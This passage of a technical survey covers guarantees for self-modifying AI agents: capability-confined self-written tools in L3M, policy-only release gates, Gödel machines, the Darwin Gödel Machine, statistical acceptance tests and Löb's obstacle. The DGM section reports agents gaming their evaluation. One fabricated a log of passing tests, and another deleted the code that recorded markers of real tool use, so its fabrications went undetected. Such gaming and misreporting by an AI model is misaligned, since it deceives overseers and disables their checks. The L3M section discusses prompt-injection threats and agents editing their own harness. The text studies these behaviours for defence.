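None of the four premises requires the producer to be honest, so the induction works as well for a stranger's module as for an agent's own. But trading modules creates a practical problem, because buyers may have different policies. A proof that a module stays within its memory won't satisfy a buyer who also wants to keep customer data secret. Sellers would need either a new proof for each of these buyers or a set of standard policies. The proof may also depend on assumptions about the buyer's other software, which the seller can't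 inspect.

Chlipala distinguishes specifications of what a module computes from isolation specifications, which require only that the module not interfere with the rest of the system. Proving that a module computes the right thing usually takes the most work. Isolation looks easier to use as a shared standard, because many different skills can satisfy the same rule and languages such as Rust already check much of it automatically.

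### Tools that an L3M agent writes for itself

L3M, Amazon's agent runtime, applies such a rule to programs that agents write for their own use. Eisenach and colleagues wrote the harness in Lean, and agents extend it in the same language. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the model, for example through instructions hidden on a web page. The policy governs what the agent can do, regardless of what the model tries.

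A human gives the agent a grant, which lists the directories, network hosts and other resources the agent may use. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each authority in the grant. A token is a value that a program must supply to perform an operation. For instance, the network token contains the list of permitted hosts, and a tool can't express a request to fetch a page without it. Only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type.

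Suppose an agent often has to collect the TODO comments in a codebase. Reading every file with the model takes many model calls. The agent can instead write a short Lean program that scans the files, and save it in its own directory. The next time the agent starts, the harness checks the program and, if it passes, makes it available to the model as a new tool.

The program's type includes a footprint, which lists the kinds of operation the program uses. The TODO scanner's footprint contains only file reading, so a person can see what authority the scanner requests without reading its code. The harness makes three checks before it admits a program.

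The first, called the seal, restricts how the program is written. The file must contain a single expression and may not use Lean's tactics, which are commands for constructing proofs. The harness checks this before Lean fully processes the expression, because that processing can run harmful code. The seal also forbids unsafe code, home-made tokens and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. The limit on axioms rules out "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

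The type check comes next. The program's author can't assume anything about the environment it will run in, so the program can affect the outside world only through the operations the harness passes to it. L3M has eleven groups of these operations, and a program can use only the groups in its footprint. If the TODO scanner tried to fetch a web page, it would fail the type check because its footprint doesn't include the network.

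Finally, the harness checks the footprint against what it allows programs to do and against the agent's tokens. A program that correctly declares network access still doesn't become a tool if the agent has no network token. An admitted program can't call the model or open a shell. It can start further agents, but their grants can't exceed the grant of the agent that wrote the program.

Unlike in Necula and Lee's scheme, the agent sends no separate proof. The program itself is the evidence, because an expression of the right type can use only the operations that the type lists. Certification therefore takes the agent very little work, but it covers only the program's authority, not whether its output is correct. A scanner that always reported finding no TODO comments, even in projects that contain them, would pass all three checks.

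The four premises of the induction have counterparts in L3M. The human's grant limits version 0, and every new program has to pass the three checks. The agent can't write to the record that contains its grant, so the hundredth program has the same limit as the first. L3M lets an agent edit its own copy of the instructions at the top of its prompt without a proof. Such an edit is a modification and may change the agent's behaviour a great deal, but it can't break the policy because no text can widen a grant.

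### What L3M proves and what it leaves open

Eisenach and colleagues state which of L3M's guarantees are theorems and which rest on something weaker:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The harness creates tokens only for authorities in the grant | Proved |
| Other code cannot forge a token | A program checks the code at every build; not proved |
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's directories | Proved for the text of the path; links to other directories need a check at run time |
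| An admitted program directly names only permitted components | Proved |
| The three checks together confine a malicious program | Argued from the design and tested; not proved |
| A new agent's grant does not exceed its parent's | Proved for the moment of creation; a human can widen the grant later |

The fifth claim is the one the induction needs. The theorems cover the form of an accepted program and the components it names directly, but not the whole process of loading it. They leave Lean's own processing and the code that performs the operations in the trusted base, along with the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the model provider's interface.

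Formalising the claims exposed at least one that needed correcting. Even a child can have more authority than the grant recorded for the first agent in the family tree. Each agent may use its own branches of the shared repository, which its stored grant doesn't list, and a child may receive access to them. Eisenach and colleagues proved a corrected limit on descendants' authority that adds these branches at each generation.

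They also say that they have no safety theorem for a whole session and have not shown that a permitted action was wise, that code the agent wrote is correct, or that a malicious Lean file can't affect the computer while the harness is loading it. The confinement argument does not cover an optional grant that allows a shell without a sandbox. Side channels, attacks that overload the system, and anything a person copies from the model's replies are also out of scope.

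Limits on authority don't ensure secrecy either. An agent that may read a key and publish files can copy the key into a published file using two permitted operations. L3M lets people split the work between one agent that can read private files but has no network access, and a second that has network access but can't read private files. If everything the first agent sends to the second fits into a fixed k bytes, at most 8k bits of private information can get out, however much the second agent publishes. This assumes that the agents have no other channel between them, such as the timing of their messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce the k-byte limit.

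The harness is harder to protect. It is a Lean program that an agent can edit like any other, and a modification that breaks a theorem can still build if the agent also rewrites the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, which is premise 4. They describe how agents could run experiments to improve one another inside L3M, but report no measured gains.

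Eisenach and colleagues did measure how much the restrictions lowered performance, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. With a shell and no review of its commands, L3M had a success rate of 41.7%. Without the shell, it could use only tools whose effects could be undone by the harness or were limited in advance by a token, and the rate fell to 27.0%. When the agents also couldn't add their own programs, the rate was 24.3%, a difference of one task. Self-written tools therefore contributed little here, although the researchers had not tuned the prompt to encourage them. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, reached 59.5% with all permission checks off. Since L3M trailed it even with a shell, the researchers attribute much of the gap to their untuned harness.

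### An agent that may change only its policy rules

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime that originally allowed much narrower modifications. The agent could propose changes only to its policy rules, such as the risk score above which it must notify someone, or a category of actions to block. The proposal format has no way to refer to the code that evaluates proposals, so an agent can't propose changes to that code.

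The system itself determines whether a proposal makes the rules stricter or looser. It can install a stricter rule automatically after a series of tests, but a looser one always needs a person's approval. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In one demonstration, the agent lowered the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so less risky actions also triggered a notice.

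In L3M, the policy stays fixed while the agent adds new code. Antahkarana allows the policy to change, but only in one direction without human approval. Its modifications carry no proofs. Instead, Soni checked all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the control system, which requires a token for every action, and found none that allowed an action without a valid token. To test that the checker could detect failures, Soni also ran it on deliberately broken models, where it found a way around the token requirement in four steps and the reuse of a token in five.

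This check is exhaustive for the model, but the model is separate from the running code and leaves out the learned component that assigns risk scores. To check that the code matches the model, the system replays records of its actions through the model and reports any that the model doesn't allow. Soni tested this with a million artificial records of legal behaviour, which all passed, and one record of a bypass, which failed.

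The rule about stricter settings is appealing because even a badly mistaken agent can only become more cautious on its own, but after enough such changes it may block almost everything. A stricter setting can also be unsafe if the code handles it badly. When someone lowered the limit in the repaired payment routine from 100 to 50, the subtraction wrapped around and the routine accepted a payment of 200. Requiring a proof about the modified routine would have exposed this error, but checking only the direction of the change would not. Tests would have caught it only if they included a counter above 50.

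Soni followed the runtime through six further releases and reports that the original guarantees held in each, as the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. This result is weaker than the induction over versions because it covers only those six releases. Soni acknowledges this and adds that all the results come from the project's own tests.

One of these releases went beyond policy rules and let the system change how it solves problems. The acceptance check for these changes must require a verified gain in accuracy, and the agent may not edit the check. Soni confirmed five such requirements for all 72 possible inputs to a model of the check. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on unseen problems rose from 20% to 70%, and the check rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that was less accurate. The exhaustive verification covers the logic for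 accepting a change, but the evidence that a particular change is an improvement is still a test score.

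## Requiring proof that a modification is an improvement

A proof that a modification is safe does not show that it improves the agent. Schmidhuber (2003) set a much stricter condition in *Gödel Machines*. His program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more benefit than continuing without it.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs for a lifetime of T steps, receiving inputs from its environment and sending outputs back. Some of the inputs are rewards, numbers measuring how well it is doing. Its original software has two parts that share the computer's time. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher writes a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog, and tries to prove that running it would be worthwhile. If the proof succeeds,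 switchprog takes over and may rewrite all of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine's goal is a utility function u, which assigns a value to each situation. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected total of all future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E_μ( r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env )

Here s is the machine's internal state, including everything in its memory. Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E_μ is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under μ, which describes how the environment tends to behave. The machine's axioms need not specify μ exactly, but they must restrict it to some set of possibilities. Developers can choose another goal, such as the worst-case reward, as long as they can state it formally.

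The proof searcher starts from axioms about:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards for inputs and the costs of computations and outputs
- how the environment may respond
- arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function

A program can contain a full description of itself because, as Schmidhuber points out, software can include a program that prints that software.

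The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, so an invalid step cannot enter the proof. A third reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed.

### Switching now or continuing to search

Before it can run switchprog, the machine must prove a target theorem. In slightly simplified notation:

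u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, switchprog runs; otherwise the machine continues with its present software. The time t₁ is slightly in the future so that the machine can finish checking first, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and the environment at that moment. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than not switching.

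A machine that doesn't switch may still improve later, because its proof searcher keeps running. Suppose a machine with 100 days left earns 10 units a day. It has found program A, which would earn 12 units a day, and its searcher would need another five days to find program B, which would earn 15. If switching takes no time, the totals are:

- run A and stop searching: 100 × 12 = 1,200
- wait for B: 5 × 10 + 95 × 15 = 1,475
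- run A and keep searching: 5 × 12 + 95 × 15 = 1,485

The target theorem is true if A keeps the proof searcher but false if A deletes it, although even then A would earn more than the present software.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this reasoning. The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of any alternative worth waiting for that the searcher would later find, so a machine that proves the inequality has shown that switching now is worth more than waiting. The left-hand side includes the effects of all the modifications the new software will make in turn, so the machine does not need separate proofs that later changes won't ruin the benefit.

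"Global" has a limited meaning here. The theorem doesn't cover better programs that the searcher would never find. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them understates the price of electricity, a valid proof can support a rewrite that loses money. The result also depends entirely on u. Schmidhuber notes that if an environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

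### Benefit and safety as things to prove

| | Proof-carrying code | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the proof | The producer, whom the consumer does not trust | The machine's own proof searcher |
| Who checks it | The consumer's proof checker | The machine itself, through instructions that allow only valid steps |
| What the proof shows | The new code obeys the safety policy | Switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search |
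| What the axioms describe | The computer and the policy | The computer, the rewards and the future behaviour of the environment |
| Whether a modification can replace the checker | No, the consumer keeps control of it | Yes, if the machine proves that this increases utility |

A proof of benefit usually requires more than a proof of safety, but it does not imply safety. If u rewards completed purchases and ignores overspending, the faulty payment routine may count as an improvement. A penalty for overspending helps but does not guarantee safety, because u is an average. If the penalty is 1,000 units of utility, a rewrite with a one-in-a-million chance of overspending loses only 0.001 units on average, so even a slight gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Requiring a PCC proof of the spending limit would exclude that rewrite.

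The induction over versions relied on a checker that no version could alter. A Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite any of its software, including its axioms, proof searcher and utility function, if it can prove by the old standards that the new version is better. Schmidhuber regards this as an advantage because the machine can speed up its own search. But to justify replacing the part that checks its proofs, the machine has to reason about the reliability of those proofs, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit how far it can do so.

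### Why proofs of benefit are rare

Some improvements are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, although pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward straight away. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. In another, the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher, and the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's remaining lifetime.

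CryptoProver could prove thousands of facts about cryptographic code because its specifications concerned only the code's inputs and outputs. Most improvements to an AI agent can't be specified that way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool seems useful, but it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Proving that it helps would require axioms, which nobody has, about the tasks users will bring and how the language model will respond to the tool in each of them.

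The Gödel machine can use experience as well as deduction. It could try a tool, record the results and prove that its expected benefit is positive given those results. But this proof needs an axiom about what past results imply about future tasks, and the developers must choose that axiom before they know whether it is true.

Finding the proof is also an obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of time that shrinks with its length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, it gets 1/10²⁰ of the time, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The searcher could improve itself, but it would first have to find a proof that the improvement was worthwhile. A language model might generate good proofs far sooner, but it would still need the axioms.

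Schmidhuber acknowledges that some beneficial rewrites have no proof, but argues that this shouldn't worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to reconcile with ordinary engineering, where people constantly make useful changes they can't prove beneficial. They try the change, measure the result, and undo it if it makes things worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

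Zhang, Hu and their co-authors built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which starts with one coding agent, a Python program that wraps a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

The DGM keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The DGM tests the resulting agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it does well. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

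Schmidhuber allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that a rewrite only has to do no harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require even that. An agent can enter its archive with a lower score than its parent. Its developers allow this because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better one possible later. The ancestry of its best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, includes two such drops.

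After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent made all the modifications, instead of the improved agents, the gains soon tapered off.

The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, well above its 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so those 50 tasks were not easier for it. The transfer tests are better evidence of a real improvement. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the same agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

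Agents in the DGM can't modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that also make the procedure for producing modifications editable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search evaluates an agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it scores an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This score is closer to Schmidhuber's utility, which also counts the later modifications that a rewrite makes possible.

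### How agents gamed the DGM's evaluation

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it helped build, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that all the unit tests had passed, although it had not run any. The agent later read the log and took it as evidence that its changes worked.

The developers then ran the DGM to try to eliminate such fabricated tool use. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained a marker, the scoring program counted it as a fabrication. The developers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the scoring functions from them.

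One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers. It still fabricated tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect this. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The developers caught the cheating because the DGM keeps a record of every change. They also report that cheating was more common when agents could see the scoring functions.

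If the score had been the utility function, a proof requirement would not have prevented the agent from deleting the markers, because the agent could have proved that doing so would raise its score. The developers had left part of the scoring mechanism inside the code that the agent was allowed to edit.

### Dividing a 5% error budget

Even without cheating, a useless modification can score well by chance. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine to limit this risk. The system compares the old and new versions under matched conditions, for example by training both from the same random seeds, and accepts the new one only if the evidence passes a statistical test. The developers set an error budget δ, meant to limit the probability of ever accepting a harmful modification.

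Small error rates add up over many modifications, so running a 5% test on each one would not keep the total risk at 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the budget. With B planned rounds, round t receives:

δ_t = δ / (t × H_B), where H_B = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/B

The shares add up to δ. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within the budget.

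Suppose the budget is 5% and an agent plans ten rounds. Then H₁₀ is about 2.929, and the first round receives 5% / 2.929 = 1.71%. In each round, the agent proposes a new bug-fixing routine and tests it on 200 randomly chosen tasks. A task counts as +1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. One of the tests in *SGM*, based on Hoeffding's inequality, accepts the new version if:

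average score − (b − a) × √( ln(1/δ_t) / (2n) ) > 0

Here n is the number of tasks, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores for a task, so b − a = 2. In round 1, the amount subtracted is 2 × √(4.07 / 400), or about 0.202. Over 200 tasks, the new version must therefore solve at least 41 more than the old one. The test becomes stricter in later rounds:

| Round | Share of the 5% budget | Extra tasks the new version must solve, out of 200 |
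|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71% | 41 |
| 2 | 0.85% | 44 |
| 5 | 0.34% | 48 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 51 |

A modification with a real gain of 10 percentage points would usually fail this test. With 2,000 tasks, a measured gain of 6.4 points would be enough to pass in round 1, but the test would require ten times the resources.

Many proposals look unpromising after a few preliminary trials, so Wu and colleagues also offer a schedule that allocates the budget only to those that reach the full test. If only the proposals in rounds 4 and 9 reach it, they receive 1.71% and 0.85% instead of 0.43% and 0.19%.

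In one experiment, the system evaluated ten sets of changes to the training of an image classifier. It accepted one, which raised average accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 random seeds. In another experiment, a change seemed to improve accuracy by 2.9 points in a short trial with four seeds. In the full test, with 12 seeds and longer training, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the system rejected it.

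Some of the reported certificates guarantee less than they appear to. Hoeffding's inequality requires every score to lie within fixed limits. For a simulated moon landing, Wu and colleagues set the limit on differences in reward at 600 points, but some differences reached 1,345. If the test caps larger differences at 600, the certificate covers only the capped values, and a rare catastrophic loss counts no more than a loss of 600.

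### Certificates without a final round

The schedule in *SGM* requires the developers to fix the number of rounds in advance, whereas an agent may keep modifying itself indefinitely. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) solves this with shares that shrink faster. The k-th full test receives:

δ_k = δ / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²)

These shares add up to δ even if the tests never end. With a 5% budget, the first test receives 3.1%, the second 0.61% and the tenth 0.026%.

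A related problem arises within a single test. Someone who checks the results after every task and stops as soon as they look good will accept too many useless modifications. An anytime-valid test accounts for this because its error rate holds however often one checks and whenever one stops. Wu and colleagues use one that works like a bet. The stake starts at 1, and each result raises or lowers it. If the modification is not an improvement, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With a 5% error budget, the stake must reach 20 for the modification to be accepted.

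In the published version, however, the stake carries over from one proposal to the next. A very good modification might raise the stake to 25, and a slightly harmful one that then reduced it to 22 would still pass. Each proposal needs a fresh stake and its own share of the budget.

The 2026 paper also considers modifications that change the data an agent will later see. For example, an agent that becomes better at fixing simple bugs may receive harder ones. The proposed acceptance rule takes a lower bound on the measured gain and subtracts ε × W₁, where ε measures how strongly changes in the agent affect its future data and W₁ measures how far apart the rewards of the original and modified agents are. The rule accepts the modification if the result is above a small negative tolerance, so it may permit a slight loss.

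Someone has to supply a value for ε, and the paper leaves open whether the whole rule is valid under this kind of feedback. The paper's live software-engineering runs also omitted the rule because it was too slow. Those runs solved four more tasks out of 52 with one model and five more with another, but these gains are not evidence that the rule works.

### A limit on model capacity

A modification with a valid proof of improvement can also make an agent worse at learning. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that makes a change whenever it can prove an immediate increase in utility. If its utility function rewards a close fit to existing data and gives a small bonus for larger models, the agent can keep enlarging its model until it can memorise any data. Every proof is correct, but a good fit no longer indicates how the model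 will do on new examples.

Wang and colleagues measure a model family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from a limited sample if and only if the capacity of all the models it can reach has a fixed upper limit. This result is compatible with Schmidhuber's theorem because his standard utility function counts future rewards, while theirs counts only the immediate gain.

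Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a modification only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε_V + τ.
- The new model belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is below a fixed limit.

Here ε_V is the largest likely gap between the measured error and the true error of any model in the family, and τ is the improvement the developers want. If ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. The old model's true error is then at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the real improvement is at least 1 point.

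The margin ε_V covers every model in the family at once, so the probability of an error does not grow with the number of modifications, and this rule doesn't need to divide an error budget among them. The agent can reuse the same validation set, provided the developers fixed the family and the thresholds before seeing it. But ε_V becomes small only when the validation set is much larger than the capacity limit. For one common type of neural network, Wang and colleagues use a bound on capacity that grows slightly faster than the number of weights. By that measure, a model with a billion weights would need many billions of validation examples.

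### What a certificate claims and what a proof claims

A statistical certificate describes how reliable a procedure is. At the 5% level, if the procedure's assumptions hold, it has at most a 5% probability of ever accepting a harmful modification. This does not mean that an accepted modification has a 95% chance of being beneficial. If every proposed modification is harmful, for example, then every accepted one is harmful too, even if the procedure rarely accepts any.

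The certificate also concerns an average. Suppose a new payment routine is much faster than the old one but overspends once in 10,000 payments. A test on 200 payments has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and the routine could earn a certificate for its speed. No valid proof could show that the routine obeys the spending limit, because such a proof has to cover every possible payment. It therefore needs no assumption about which payments the agent will make or how often. But a proof that a routine obeys the limit can't show that the routine is faster than the old one, or that the agent buys anything useful.

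A Gödel machine's proof could show that a modification is an improvement, given axioms about the future environment. A statistical certificate needs no such axioms and no account of how the agent works, but it assumes that the test tasks are an independent random sample of the tasks the agent will face. If users bring different tasks next month, the gain may disappear even if the calculation was correct. Correlated results are also a problem. If the 200 tasks are really ten tasks repeated twenty times each, the test counts ten pieces of evidence as 200 and greatly overstates the confidence they justify. Wu and colleagues' claim that their certificates remain valid but become more cautious when results are correlated or conditions drift is therefore not true in general.

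A consumer can ask for both a proof that the modification obeys the safety policy and a statistical test of whether it helps. If the test accepts a modification that is not an improvement by chance, that modification still obeys the safety policy.

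## Modifications that change the checker

The induction over versions requires a fixed checker, but an agent such as a Gödel machine may have good reasons to replace it. For example, a checker that accepted common patterns of reasoning as single steps could make long proofs much shorter. Suppose the agent submits a new checker as a modification, and the old checker has to accept or reject it.

### Why a checker cannot approve its equal

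Let T be the theory (a set of axioms with rules of inference) whose proofs the old checker accepts. Let safe(m) be the claim that modification m obeys the policy, and let Prov(S) be the claim that S has a proof in T. The old checker installs m only if it receives a proof of safe(m) in T.

Suppose the new checker also accepts proofs in T and is simply faster. The agent might argue for it as follows:

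1. If the new checker accepts m, then Prov(safe(m)).
2. If Prov(safe(m)), then safe(m).
3. Therefore, if the new checker accepts m, then safe(m).

The old checker needs a proof in T of line 3, for every m. Line 1 describes what a program does, and T can prove it like other facts about programs. Line 2 amounts to the claim that T is right about safety. People who use the old checker already believe this, or they would not install anything it accepts, but their belief is not a proof in T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little T can prove of this kind:

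if T proves "Prov(S) ⇒ S", then T proves S

If T proved line 2 for every m, it would therefore prove safe(m) for every m, including the faulty payment routine. But T can also prove that this routine is unsafe, by calculating one case in which it overspends. T would then be inconsistent and would prove every formula.

The new checker accepts every valid proof in T, so line 3 implies line 2, and a cleverer argument for line 3 would not help. The new checker's speed makes no difference either, and the old checker could not approve even an exact copy of itself in this way.

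Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If S is the false claim 0 = 1, then "Prov(S) ⇒ S" means that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Proofs are finite strings of symbols, and one can encode them as numbers, so Prov(S) is a claim about numbers that T can express. The argument uses three facts about it:

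- If T proves S, then T proves Prov(S), because checking a finite proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- T proves that if Prov(P ⇒ Q) and Prov(P), then Prov(Q), because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
- T proves that if Prov(S), then Prov(Prov(S)). This is the calculation about checking proofs again, now carried out inside T.

Assume that T proves Prov(S) ⇒ S. A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets a program print its own text, so there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "Prov(L) ⇒ S". T then proves each of these lines:

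1. L ⇒ (Prov(L) ⇒ S), by the construction of L.
2. Prov(L) ⇒ Prov(Prov(L) ⇒ S), by joining the proof of line 1 to a proof of L.
3. Prov(L) ⇒ (Prov(Prov(L)) ⇒ Prov(S)), by joining proofs again.
4. Prov(L) ⇒ Prov(Prov(L)), by the last of the three facts.
5. Prov(L) ⇒ Prov(S), from lines 3 and 4.
6. Prov(L) ⇒ S, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
8. Prov(L), because T has just proved L.
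9. S, from lines 6 and 8.

Only line 6 uses the assumption, and no line depends on what S is about. The theorem gives no reason to doubt T, since everything T proves may be true even though T cannot prove that it is.

### Ever weaker successors

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is right. Let T₀ be some ordinary theory of arithmetic, and let T₁ have the same axioms plus, for every claim S, the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S". T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent whose checker uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another checker.

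Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand replacements, but each successor can prove less than the one before, even though the replacements are meant to be improvements. For example, T₁₀₀₀ proves that T₉₉₉ is consistent, which T₉₉₉ itself does not prove. Starting with a theory that contains the axioms of all the numbered ones does not help either. An agent with that theory could approve a successor that uses any of the numbered theories, but it would have to pick one. If it picked T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, it would then have a million replacements left.

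The agent cannot move up the chain from T₀ to T₁ either. T₁ includes all of T₀, so a proof in T₀ that T₁ is sound would also prove that T₀ is sound, and Löb's theorem rules out such a proof in T₀.

### Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. In the simplest version of this setup, the proof fails for the reason above, which the paper names the Löbian obstacle.

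An agent that could work out each of its successor's actions in advance and prove each one good would avoid the obstacle, but it would not need the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) argues that a self-improving agent must reason about a smarter successor in general terms, because it cannot predict the successor's actions in detail. An acceptance check for new proof checkers must also rely on general reasoning, because nobody can list in advance the modifications that a new checker will accept.

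Fallenstein and Soares also discuss the opposite failure, in which an agent relies on its successors too readily. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. Each day it proves that its next version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the button alone. If every version reasons this way, none of them ever presses it. A solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to let an agent rely on later versions without letting it leave everything to them.

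*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, 2015) implements a way of getting from "S has a proof" to S in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). The method relies on a model of HOL, a mathematical structure in which HOL's axioms, and therefore everything HOL proves, are true. HOL cannot prove that it has a model, since this would prove its own consistency. The paper therefore assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists, and uses it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4. If S has a proof, S is true in the model. Suitable claims mean the same inside and outside the model, so if S is one of them, S holds.

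This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because "has a proof" refers to HOL without the added assumption. Like the step from T₁ to T₀, it uses up one assumption. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and use proofs that hold at every level of the hierarchy. These assumptions are far stronger than any that a proof about a payment routine would need. The method covers only claims whose meaning stays the same inside and outside the model.

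### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four situations in which the obstacle stops a machine from doing something that seems plainly reasonable. The machine reasons in T and may take a certain action once it has proved a sentence A.

In one case, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Even if the machine can prove that the assistant works perfectly, it can conclude only Prov(A). To conclude A, it has to fetch the proof and check every line. In another case, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

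Weaver points out that both problems disappear if the machine may act on Prov(A) as well as on A. The machine's builders take the step from Prov(A) to A when they write this rule, so T does not have to prove that the step is valid.

The rule does not cover the other two cases. The machine may prove that A(n) has a proof for every number n without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, T can prove that, for every number g, the statement "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof. Either g encodes no such proof, and a calculation shows this, or it does, and then T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof, which is its own consistency. The machine may also prove "A or Prov(A)" without proving either half, although both halves seem to justify the action.

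To handle all four cases, Weaver adds the notion of an assertible sentence, one for which a perfect rational justification exists. The axioms allow the machine to go from A to "A is assertible" but include no general principle for going back. They also don't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. The machine may then act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A.

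The machine acts without a proof of A, so its safety depends on the rule for acting. Weaver shows that this rule is safe if the underlying theory proves only true statements about numbers. Consistency alone is not enough. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can be extended with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that the extended theory is consistent too. But a machine using the extended theory could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and then that every sentence is assertible, which would justify every action.

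A successor that acts on its own is harder to deal with than an assistant that only reports proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff have two constructions in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, while none falls below a set level of deductive power. Weaver calls these clever but finds that they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. His own solution shares it. He introduces symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms:

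κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

No whole numbers satisfy all of these equations, because whole numbers can't keep decreasing by one forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and whole numbers can satisfy those, so the axioms cause no contradiction.

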